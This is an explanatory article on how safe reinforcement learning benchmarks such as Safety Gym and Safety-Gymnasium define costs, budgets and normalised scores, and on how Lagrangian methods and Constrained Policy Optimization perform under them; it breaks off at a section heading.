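# How safe reinforcement learning benchmarks score constraint satisfaction, and what a zero-violation contest would change

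## What does a safe reinforcement learning benchmark measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in a real or simulated *environment*. It observes the environment's *state*, chooses an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*, which is higher when the task goes well. One attempt at the task from start to finish is an *episode*, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is the *return*. The agent learns a *policy*, which is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to increase its average return.

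At first the agent does not know which actions work, so it has to try them, and some are dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that launched the oldest of the three benchmarks described below, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training the arm may flail at random and hit anyone standing nearby. In a simulator this hurts nobody. Ray, Achiam and Amodei pointed out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most of the field's successes up to then had come from simulators, but they expected training to move into the real world for tasks that involve people or systems too complex to simulate well. Researchers call the problem of avoiding harm during training *safe exploration*. Even after training, a policy can earn a high return and still behave unsafely.

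A safe reinforcement learning benchmark is a set of standard tasks, usually simulated, for comparing algorithms on both performance and safety. At each time step, the environment returns a reward and a *cost*, which is above zero when something unsafe happens, such as a robot touching an obstacle. A time step with a cost above zero is an *unsafe step*. The benchmark's measure of safety depends on how it adds up the costs and what total it still counts as safe.

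### Why the cost stays apart from the reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong would be simpler, but it may not prevent unsafe behavior. OpenAI's post gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay is high enough, the car can make more money by driving recklessly, even after the fines.

In an invented example, a driver gains 20 points for each trip and loses 50 for each collision. A careful driver completes 4 trips in an hour without a collision and scores 80. A reckless driver completes 10 trips with 2 collisions and scores 200 − 100 = 100, so an agent that maximises return will learn to drive recklessly. If the penalty for a collision is 70, the reckless driver scores only 60, less than the careful driver's 80. The two score the same at a penalty of 60, but a designer can calculate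 that figure only by knowing how each kind of driver performs, and nobody knows that before training.

Ray and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, arguing that no formula can convert a safety requirement into the right penalty before the algorithm has run. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything. They add that a fixed penalty does not keep the agent safe during training, even if it eventually produces a safe policy.

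Designers can instead choose the acceptable collision rate at the outset and let the algorithm find the penalty. In the common *Lagrangian* methods, the algorithm maximises return minus λ times the excess cost, and raises λ while the cost is above the limit. Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements have a natural stopping point, beyond which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. Unlike a fixed penalty, a limit specifies such a point.

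Critics reply that someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one will produce an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward does. Ray and colleagues accept that costs need specifying, but conjecture that they carry over better between tasks. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Neither side disputes that the designer still has to choose a number, which is now the acceptable amount of cost instead of the size of the penalty. People can at least discuss an acceptable amount of cost in terms of outcomes.

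### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, where these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_k$, each with a limit $d_1, \dots, d_k$. The problem is then to find

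$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J_r(\pi), \qquad \Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k\}.$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, and $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is its expected total of the $i$-th cost. "Expected" means averaged over all possible episodes, which vary with chance in the starting position, the environment and the policy's own choices. $\Pi_C$ is the set of policies that keep within every limit, and $\pi^*$ is the policy in that set with the highest expected return. The limit $d$ is called the *cost budget*.

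Many definitions also discount costs over time by multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an unsafe step at $t = 500$ counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Ray and colleagues used the undiscounted sum in their experiments, so every unsafe step counts equally.

The model does not specify when the limit has to hold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) separates algorithms that aim for safety once training has converged from those that also try to guarantee it during training.

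### Four forms of safety constraint

A limit on the expected total is only one way to write a safety requirement. Wachi and colleagues list seven common formulations. Four basic forms are enough to show how much they can differ.

| Form | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$ | Averaged over episodes, the total cost stays within the budget. |
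| Probability of a high total | $P\left(\sum_t c_t \ge C\right) \le \delta$ | At most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes reach a total cost of $C$. |
| Expected cost in each state | $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[c(s,a)] \le \varepsilon$ for every state $s$ | In any state, the average cost of the agent's next action stays within $\varepsilon$. |
| Hard constraint | $P(c_t = 0 \text{ for all } t) = 1$ | With probability one, an episode contains no unsafe step. |

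A limit on a total suits some hazards well. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before using up its battery. Only the total energy used matters, since no single moment of consumption is unsafe. But the driver needs that total to stay within the battery's capacity on every trip, and a car that meets the limit on average may still run out of charge on some of them. The second form with $\delta = 0$ is closer to what the driver wants.

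A limit on expected total cost does not guarantee that every episode stays within the limit. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the budget is 25, the usual figure in the Safety-Gymnasium suite. Policy A has 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while Policy B has 250 in every tenth episode and none in the rest. Both average 25 per episode, so both meet the limit.

The other forms treat them differently:

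- **A limit on high totals.** If at most 5% of episodes may reach a total of 100, A passes and B fails, because B reaches 250 in 10% of episodes. If the rule is that at most 20% of episodes may contain any unsafe step at all, the verdicts swap: B passes, and A fails every time.
- **A limit in each state.** The totals do not settle this one, because the answer depends on where the unsafe steps occur. Wachi and colleagues give a related version with a limit at each time step. If episodes last 1,000 steps and both policies spread their unsafe steps evenly, the expected cost at each step is 0.025 for both. If B's unsafe steps all fall in the first 250 steps of its bad episodes, the figure there rises to 0.1.
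- **A hard constraint.** Both fail, although nine in ten of B's episodes are *violation-free*, meaning that they contain no unsafe step, and none of A's are.

Whether A or B is the safer policy depends on how much harm an unsafe step represents. If it means slight wear on a gearbox, A's steady 25 unsafe steps per episode may be preferable to B's occasional 250. If it means a collision with a person, neither policy is fit for use, though B causes harm in far fewer episodes.

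In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) guarantee with high probability that every policy their algorithm selects during learning has an expected cost within the budget. They note that an individual run may still exceed it.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety requirements in three levels. Hard constraints are at the top, probabilistic constraints are in the middle, and at the lowest level a system only encourages constraint satisfaction. The standard constraint in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a limit on expected total cost, belongs to the lowest level.

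Their middle level sets a probability of safety for each time step, which is a much weaker requirement than the same probability for the whole episode. If each step has a 99% chance of being safe and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

### Why an expected cost of zero is a hard constraint

The first and last rows of the table describe the same requirement when the budget is zero and no cost is negative. Let $S$ be the total cost of an episode. Since $S$ is never negative, any chance of a positive total would make its average positive. An average of zero therefore means that, with probability one, $S = 0$ and every cost in the sum is zero. Conversely, if every cost is zero, the average is zero. The same holds with discounting, because every factor $\gamma^t$ is positive.

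In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this fact to express a hard constraint as an ordinary CMDP, so they can apply existing algorithms to it.

An average just above zero is still useful because it limits the share of episodes that can contain a violation. When a benchmark counts each unsafe step as 1, the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, a bound that Wachi and colleagues derive from Boole's inequality. An average of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at least 99% of episodes are violation-free. The bound is uninformative at an average of 25, because a probability can never exceed 1.

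If costs can be negative, a budget of zero can allow some unsafe episodes, because safe steps offset unsafe ones. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cost designed this way. For an episode of $T+1$ steps, an unsafe state costs $1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and a safe one costs $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$, so the undiscounted total is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps both the expected number of unsafe steps and the probability of any unsafe step at or below $\delta$.

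A policy that meets the cumulative limit also meets the limit on unsafe episodes, but a policy that meets the limit on unsafe episodes may not meet the cumulative one. For example, a policy that takes 50 unsafe steps in one episode and none in the other 99 meets a 1% limit on unsafe episodes, yet it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, fifty times the cumulative limit.

All of this concerns the true expectation. Vignola and colleagues point out that computing it would take infinitely many episodes, so researchers estimate it from a finite number. A measured average of zero is therefore evidence that a hard constraint holds, but doesn't prove it.

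### Three suites and their different "violations"

OpenAI released Safety Gym on 21 November 2019. In each of its 18 constrained environments, one of three simulated robots has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box through a cluttered space while avoiding hazards.

Safety-Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, rebuilt Safety Gym and added robots, camera-based tasks and tasks with several agents. Researchers still use it. For example, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on eight of its tasks, checking each method against the suite's cost limit before comparing rewards.

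The third suite, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), came from the University of Toronto and was released between the other two. It was built to compare reinforcement learning with methods from control engineering, on a cart that balances a pole and on simplified quadrotor drones that move in one or two dimensions.

All three benchmarks use the term "constraint violation", or simply "violation", but with different meanings, and readers who assume the meaning is the same will misread the results. Ray and colleagues define it as the amount by which average episode cost exceeds the budget, so it is zero for any policy within the budget. Ji and colleagues mark a result as a violation when its average cost is above the limit of 25. In safe-control-gym, the constraint applies at every step, and Yuan and colleagues report the fraction of time that a controller violates it.

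Policies A and B both have zero violation by Safety Gym's measure, and both comply with Safety-Gymnasium's limit. But if their episodes last 1,000 steps and each unsafe step breaks a stated constraint, both are in violation 2.5% of the time by safe-control-gym's measure. Two terms help avoid confusing these meanings of "violation". An *unsafe step* is a single step on which something goes wrong, and a *budget overrun* is an average episode cost above the budget. A policy can have thousands of unsafe steps and no budget overrun.

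## How does Safety Gym turn unsafe steps into a score?

Safety Gym's three robots differ in how hard they are to control. Point, the simplest, can turn and move forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate to steer and to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must first learn to walk. The three tasks are Goal, Button and Push. In Button, only pressing the highlighted button counts as a success. After each success in any task, a new target appears and the episode continues until it reaches 1,000 steps.

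Each pairing of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and lets researchers check that an algorithm can learn the task. Level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many, and these two levels make up the 18 constrained environments. Objects start every episode in new random positions, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe route.

Safety Gym has five kinds of unsafe element. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not. Vases are light blocks that it should not touch or move. Pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects that the robot has to avoid. The fifth kind is the wrong buttons in the Button task, which the robot should not press.

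Safety Gym treats an object as unsafe only if the environment's designer turns on a constraint for it. The suite's instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, warn that adding an obstacle does not do this automatically. In the level 1 Goal environments, for example, hitting the vase does not count as unsafe, and neither does hitting the pillar in the level 1 Push environments.

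### From one contact to an average

In the copy of Safety Gym included in zifanwu's repository *CAL* (2024), the simulator advances the physics ten times on each time step and then checks positions and contacts once. It calculates a cost for each kind of unsafe element, adds these costs, and replaces any positive total with 1. The documentation of ALF, a software library that can load Safety Gym, describes the same rule. A robot that stands in two hazards while touching a vase therefore incurs a cost of 1 on that step, the same as a robot that grazes the edge of one hazard.

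If the crossing takes 12 steps, it incurs a cost of 12. Later in the episode, the robot bumps a vase, stays in contact with it for 2 steps, and leaves it sliding for 3 more. In this code, a moving vase incurs a cost whether or not the robot is still touching it, so the bump adds 5 and the episode's total cost is 17.

Ray and colleagues then average the cost over episodes. For Point and Car, they collected 30,000 steps, or 30 full episodes, between policy updates. If 15 of those episodes each have a cost of 17 and the other 15 each have a cost of 37, the average is 27, which is 2 over a budget of 25.

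The episode cost counts unsafe time steps without measuring how severe they are, so a slow crossing of a hazard adds more to it than a fast one, and a hard collision adds no more than a gentle touch of the same length. A contact that begins and ends between two checks may not be counted. The code can instead return graded costs, such as one based on how far the robot is inside a hazard, but all the benchmark environments use costs of 0 or 1.

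### Who sets the budget

Safety Gym supplies costs but no budget, which Ray and colleagues think the system designer should choose. In their own experiments, they used a budget of 25 per episode for every environment. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a policy can spend up to 2.5% of its time in an unsafe condition and still satisfy that constraint.

The budget of 25 is also the code's default for computing scores, but researchers can change it. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) ran experiments on the same suite with budgets from 25 to 200. At 200, a robot can be unsafe for a fifth of every episode and still comply. Saying that an agent "satisfies the constraint in Safety Gym" therefore means little without stating the budget.

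### The three normalised scores

Returns and costs differ greatly from one environment to another, so they cannot simply be averaged. Ray and colleagues divide them by the results of a reference agent, which they trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and here it ignored the costs altogether. For an environment $E$, let $J_r^E$, $J_c^E$ and $\rho_c^E$ be the reference agent's average return, average episode cost and cost rate. The *cost rate* $\rho_c$ is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. The normalised return, budget overrun and cost rate are then

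$$\bar J_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^E}, \qquad \bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_c^E - d)}, \qquad \bar\rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^E},$$

where $d$ is the budget and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. The return and the overrun describe the policy at the end of training, while the cost rate covers the whole of training.

Take an environment where the reference agent's average cost is 75, close to its actual figure of 73.8 for Doggo in the level 1 Goal task. With a budget of 25, a policy whose average cost is 30 has a normalised overrun of

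$$\frac{30 - 25}{75 - 25} = 0.1.$$

A policy with an average cost of 25 scores 0, and so does a policy with no unsafe steps at all.

The denominator varies widely between environments. The reference agent's cost is 29.958 in the level 1 Push task with Doggo, less than 5 above the budget, and 311.922 in the level 2 Button task with Doggo. A policy with an average cost of 30 exceeds the budget by 5 unsafe steps in both environments, but it scores about 1.01 in Push and 0.017 in Button. When researchers average over environments, an extra unsafe step in Push counts nearly 58 times as much as one in Button.

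The formula can fail when the budget is looser. If $d$ is 50, the reference agent is already within budget in the level 1 Push tasks with Point and Doggo, so the denominator becomes $10^{-6}$ and a single unsafe step above the budget gives a score of one million.

### Ranking rules

Ray and colleagues propose two rules for comparing agents in one environment. Any agent that exceeds the budget ranks below every agent that stays within it, however high its return. If two agents stay within the budget and have trained for the same number of steps, one *dominates* the other when it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither ranks above the other.

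The final policy's cost counts only as a pass or fail against the budget. Two agents with equal returns and equal cost rates rank equally, even if one ends training with an average cost of 25 and the other with 0. Going below the budget helps an agent only if it lowers the agent's cost rate during training.

Comparisons over many environments apply the same rules to the averaged scores, except that the average overrun only has to be zero "or within noise of zero". The noise has no numerical definition, so someone has to judge whether a small positive average counts as a pass.

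### Why they chose the cost rate

Earlier researchers had mostly compared training runs by looking at cost curves or counting entries into undesired states. Ray and colleagues wanted a single number that covered everything the agent did while learning. They chose the cost rate, $\rho_c$, and expected the choice to be controversial. Their main argument is that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step of training. They also point out that, unlike total cost, it can be used to compare runs of different lengths. If episodes last $T$ steps and the budget is $d$, the average episode during training was within budget exactly when $\rho_c T \le d$. For $T = 1{,}000$ and $d = 25$, that means a cost rate of at most 0.025.

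A cost rate of 0.025 amounts to 250,000 unsafe steps over the 10 million steps of a Point or Car training run. A run with that many unsafe steps still counts as approximately satisfying the constraint.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which introduced Safety Gym, argues that unsafe steps should count even when they fall within the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. It therefore rejects counting only the cost above the budget.

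The Safety Gym paper acknowledges two weaknesses in the cost rate. First, a very long run can dilute the effect of unsafe behavior early in training. If an agent takes 200,000 unsafe steps in its first million steps and none afterwards, its cost rate is 0.02 after 10 million steps and 0.002 after 100 million, although the harm is the same. Second, the cost rate doesn't show how much cost varies between episodes. An agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode and one that swings between 0 and 50 can both have a cost rate of 0.025, though the steady agent is clearly preferable.

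The 2020 paper on Lagrangian methods by Stooke and colleagues uses the kind of measure that the Safety Gym paper had rejected. It adds up the amount by which average cost exceeds the budget at each update in a training run. The steady agent scores 0, and the swinging agent adds 25 to its score each time its cost reaches 50. But an agent that never has an unsafe step also scores 0, so the measure reflects the swings above the budget but not differences in cost below it.

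Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that neither episode cost nor cost rate distinguishes one long unsafe stretch from several short ones. Their example is two paths with similar total costs, one with 8 unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most 3 in a row. Their measure divides the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, keeps the largest value in each batch of episodes, and averages these values over a period of training. They argue that a long stay in an unsafe area does more harm than a few brief entries, and that brief entries teach the agent more about where the boundary lies.

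This scoring is reasonable for heat or excessive speed, where damage builds up with exposure. It is less reasonable for collisions with people, since eight separate one-step collisions would score better than a single collision lasting eight steps.

### The Lagrangian method

Before Safety Gym, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed in *Constrained Policy Optimization* how badly a fixed penalty can fail. They rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe zone. The robot incurred very large penalties when the penalty coefficient was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

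A Lagrangian method instead adjusts the coefficient $\lambda$ during training, looking for a solution of

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

In practice the algorithm runs some episodes, measures their average cost, improves the policy a little for the current $\lambda$, and updates the coefficient by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + K\,(J_c - d)\bigr),$$

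where $K$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $K = 0.01$, a budget of 25 and an average cost of 75, each update raises $\lambda$ by 0.5. The unsafe behaviour becomes steadily less profitable until the agent learns to avoid it.

When the cost has fallen to 25, $\lambda$ is at its peak, so the penalty keeps pushing the cost down. Then $\lambda$ shrinks, and the agent drifts back towards risky behaviour until the cost is over the budget again. This cycle can cause the swings that the cost rate hides. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or an overshoot that was slow to settle, in most Safety Gym environments.

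They recognised the update rule as integral control, in which the correction depends on accumulated past errors. They added a term for the current excess cost and another for any recent rise in cost, which can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the budget. In the level 1 Button task with Doggo, the term for current excess damped the oscillations at budgets from 50 to 200. A larger $K$ can also remove the oscillations, but in their experiments it eventually lowered the return. Ji and colleagues later reported that the method also reduced time spent over the limit in Safety-Gymnasium.

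### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the budget, where a Lagrangian method aims only for a final policy that complies. At each update it predicts the cost of a new policy from data gathered with the old one, and rejects changes that it predicts will exceed the budget. From the current policy $\pi_k$ it looks for the new policy $\pi$ that solves

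$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_r(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

Here the *advantages* $A_r$ and $A_c$ are how much more return or cost an action leads to than the old policy's average in that state. Both expectations use states from the old policy and actions from the new one. $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. Keeping it below $\delta$ confines each update to a *trust region*, where predictions from old data should still be accurate.

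If the algorithm could solve this problem exactly, the discounted cost of the new policy would satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, a}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $a$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. The guarantee is thus one of near-satisfaction, and it can be very loose. Eckel and colleagues ran CPO with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and with these settings the second term is about $1{,}400\,a$. When no step costs more than 1, discounted cost can never exceed 100. The bound therefore guarantees nothing once $a$ is above roughly 0.07.

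Practical versions also solve the problem only approximately, using linear approximations of the return and the cost, both estimated from samples. If a bad update leaves the policy so far over budget that no permitted change would bring it back, the algorithm temporarily takes steps aimed only at reducing cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by using a learned predictor that raised the cost when the robot was likely to enter an unsafe state soon.

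"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on tasks where a single robot circled inside a safe zone or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while a Lagrangian-type method often corrected too much or too little.

### The 2019 baseline results

Ray and colleagues tested CPO again on Safety Gym, alongside PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older algorithm that CPO derives from. They ran PPO and TRPO both without constraints and with a Lagrangian penalty. Each algorithm was run with three random seeds per environment. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, all with a budget of 25. The following averages cover all 18 environments at the end of training.

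| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised budget overrun | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO kept more than three quarters of the reference return but exceeded the budget in almost every environment, so the ranking rules place it below both Lagrangian methods. Neither Lagrangian method averages an overrun of exactly zero, but Ray and colleagues judged that both "more-or-less reliably" enforce the constraint. If both pass, the rules do not rank one above the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate. With only three runs per environment, differences this small would be weak evidence.

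With these reference scores, an agent that incurred exactly the budgeted cost rate of 0.025 in every environment would have an average normalised cost rate of 0.250. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.245 and TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.265, so both incurred about as much cost as the budget permitted, averaged over the whole of training. The update rule for $\lambda$ should produce this result, since it relaxes the penalty whenever the cost falls below the budget.

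Return was much lower in environments with denser unsafe elements. TRPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.509 on the level 1 environments and 0.153 on level 2, and slightly exceeded the cost limit on both.

CPO's poor performance reversed the 2017 result, and OpenAI called it surprising. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain it. Ray and colleagues attribute it to approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks in the earlier tests. They also left out the learned predictor that served as a safety margin in 2017, though CPO had nearly satisfied the constraint without it then. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), a paper on trust-region methods, argues more specifically that CPO tends to overshoot the limit because it relies on noisy estimates of the cost advantage and the constraint affects its updates only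 when the policy is already near the limit.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Ray and colleagues tuned each algorithm by hand and cautioned that the results did not show the best each could do. OpenAI has since archived the code, and Safety-Gymnasium has replaced the suite. CPO is still used as a comparison in *CSPO* (2026) and as the basis for a new method in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

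### Doggo: within noise of the budget, with no return

The averages over 18 environments conceal a large difference between robots. On the six Point environments, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of the reference return with an overrun of 0.014. The results for the six Doggo environments were much worse:

| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised budget overrun | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
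| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.218 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.277 |
| CPO | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.878 |

PPO-Lagrangian's agents came close to the budget, but their average return was zero, meaning they made no useful progress on the tasks. If their overrun of 0.021 counts as noise, they still rank above CPO's agents, which reached more than half the reference return but exceeded the budget by as much as agents trained without any constraint.

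An overrun of 0.021 is hard to interpret because the denominators are unequal. It could come from an excess of about 36 unsafe steps per episode in the level 2 Button task alone, or from less than one in the level 1 Push task.

PPO-Lagrangian earned zero return with the Doggo robot, yet its average normalised cost rate was 0.218, only slightly below the roughly 0.234 of an agent exactly on budget throughout training. Unconstrained PPO had learned to walk with Doggo, and the Lagrangian methods had learned to complete tasks within the budget with the Point robot. Ray and colleagues concluded that learning to walk safely needed further research.

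## What counts as safe in Safety-Gymnasium and the benchmarks that followed?

Safety Gym depended on mujoco-py, a library that connects Python programs to the physics simulator MuJoCo. The library's developers stopped maintaining it after 2021. According to a comparison published with the Safety-Gymnasium software, mujoco-py was last changed on 19 November 2021, and Safety Gym used an older release from October 2019. The library also required particular compiler versions, which made the benchmark tedious to install.

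Ji and colleagues dropped mujoco-py and connected Safety-Gymnasium directly to MuJoCo. They kept Safety Gym's three robots and added a racing car and a four-legged "ant". They also added tasks with a speed limit, tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, and tasks in which several agents each control part of one robot's body. In another group of tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball while certain finger joints must stay within a restricted range. They also released SafePO, a library of 16 baseline algorithms.

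### A pass mark of 1.00

For the return, Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's method of dividing by the result of PPO trained without constraints. For the cost, it divides by the limit:

$$\bar J^R = \frac{J^R}{J^R_{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar J^C = \frac{J^C}{25}.$$

$J^R$ is a policy's average return per episode, and $J^C$ is its average cost per episode. A policy complies if $\bar J^C$ is at most 1.00. For each task, Ji and colleagues highlight the compliant policy with the highest return as optimal.

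This removes one fault of Safety Gym's score, in which an extra unsafe step could count far more in one environment than in another. In Safety-Gymnasium, an extra unit of cost adds 0.04 to the score on every task. The new score also distinguishes policies below the limit. An average cost of 5 scores 0.20 and one of 25 scores 1.00, while Safety Gym's overrun would be zero for both. But this difference doesn't affect the verdict or the ranking. The main results no longer include the cost rate, Safety Gym's measure of safety during training.

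### Reading the results table

Six of the algorithms scored as follows on PointGoal1, the suite's level 1 Goal task with the Point robot. RCPO is another Lagrangian method, and PCPO is a variant of CPO.

| Algorithm | Average cost | Normalised cost | Normalised return | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 48.20 | 1.93 | 1.00 | No |
| CPO | 27.44 | 1.10 | 0.78 | No |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 22.87 | 0.91 | 0.72 | Yes |
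| PCPO | 20.48 | 0.82 | 0.71 | Yes |
| RCPO | 24.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | Yes |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.62 | 1.50 | 0.47 | No |

TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first, with an average cost of about 23 per episode. PCPO's cost is 2.4 lower, but this doesn't count towards its rank, and its slightly lower return puts it second. CPO has a higher return than either but fails because its cost is 2.4 over the limit. These averages come from ten evaluation runs and a few random seeds, so differences this small may be due to chance.

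PPO-Lagrangian's failure depends on the implementation. Ji and colleagues also tested OpenAI's original code on this task, and it passed comfortably, scoring 0.77 for cost and 0.66 for return. They warn that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to their settings, such as the penalty's initial value and how fast it changes. A pass or fail in the table therefore applies to one tuned implementation, and another implementation of the same algorithm may get the opposite result.

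The return scores can also mislead when the reference agent is weak, and the clearest example is PointPush1, where the Point robot pushes a box. RCPO scores 5.30 there because its average return was 4.35, while PPO, which was free to ignore safety, averaged only 0.82. In principle, the best policy without constraints is at least as good as the best policy with them, so a ratio this far above 1 suggests a weak reference agent. PPO had barely learned to push the box, and any average over tasks that includes PointPush1 will overstate RCPO's performance.

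Dividing by a strong reference agent's scores doesn't prevent an agent from counting as successful while doing almost none of the task, either. In the level 2 Goal task with the four-legged Doggo, PPO earned a return of 42.04 at a cost of 123.30. All eight constrained algorithms kept their cost below 4, so they all comply, but none earned a return above 0.28. Under the rule, the agent with 0.28 is the optimal policy.

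On the velocity tasks, where a robot has to run forwards without exceeding a speed limit, Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms keep their average cost within the cost limit, but their table has four exceptions among 48 results. Three are small: TRPO-Lagrangian scores 1.01 with the HalfCheetah robot, and PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS score 1.11 and 1.30 with Swimmer. The fourth is TRPO-Lagrangian's 2.38 with Humanoid, an average cost of 59.85. The safe algorithms still generally reduced cost by a large amount. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, had 98% less cost than PPO on these tasks and 45% less return.

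Much of that lost return results from how the designers chose the speed limits. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, each limit is half the top speed of a PPO agent trained for a million steps. Since these tasks reward the robot for going faster, a robot that obeys the limit will probably get a much lower return than PPO. The limits have also changed between versions. Humanoid's fell from 2.35 to 1.41 metres per second and Swimmer's rose almost fivefold, so results from different versions are not comparable.

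### Which costs count unsafe steps

In Safety Gym's benchmark environments, an average cost of 25 means 25 unsafe steps. In Safety-Gymnasium this depends on the hazard. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation of its objects, the *Safe Velocity* page and the paper define the main costs like this:

| Unsafe event | Cost on that step |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the speed limit | 1 |
| Moving a restricted finger joint out of its range | 1 |
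| Leaving the permitted area in the Circle task | 1 |
| Touching a pillar or pressing a wrong button | A fixed amount |
| Entering a hazard | A fixed amount × (hazard's radius − distance from its centre) |

Each step over the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, so TRPO-Lagrangian's Humanoid agents broke the limit on about 60 steps per episode. The paper instead describes this cost as the robot's speed, but its results fit the 0-or-1 rule. PPO's average cost with Ant is 943.57. If the cost at each step were the robot's speed, an agent running at around twice the limit of 2.62 metres per second would accumulate a cost of several thousand in 1,000 steps.

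In the Circle tasks, the cost apparently accrues on every step the robot spends outside the boundary. The documentation lists a cost of 1 when the robot crosses the boundary outwards, which could mean once per crossing. But PPO averages a cost of 828.50 with Doggo in the level 1 task, which is far too high to come from separate crossings.

Hazards are the difficult case because the formula assigns a lower cost to a step near the edge than to one near the centre. If a hazard has a radius of 0.2 and the fixed amount is 1, each step inside it adds at most 0.2, so a total of 25 takes at least 125 steps. PointGoal1's cost comes entirely from hazards. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight of them in the level 1 tasks, plus a vase that carries no cost. TRPO-Lagrangian's 22.87 therefore equals about 23 unsafe steps only if the environment rounds every positive cost up to 1, as Safety Gym's benchmark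 environments do. If it uses the formula as written, there were more unsafe steps.

### "Strongly Safe", "Strongly Unsafe" and the worst episodes

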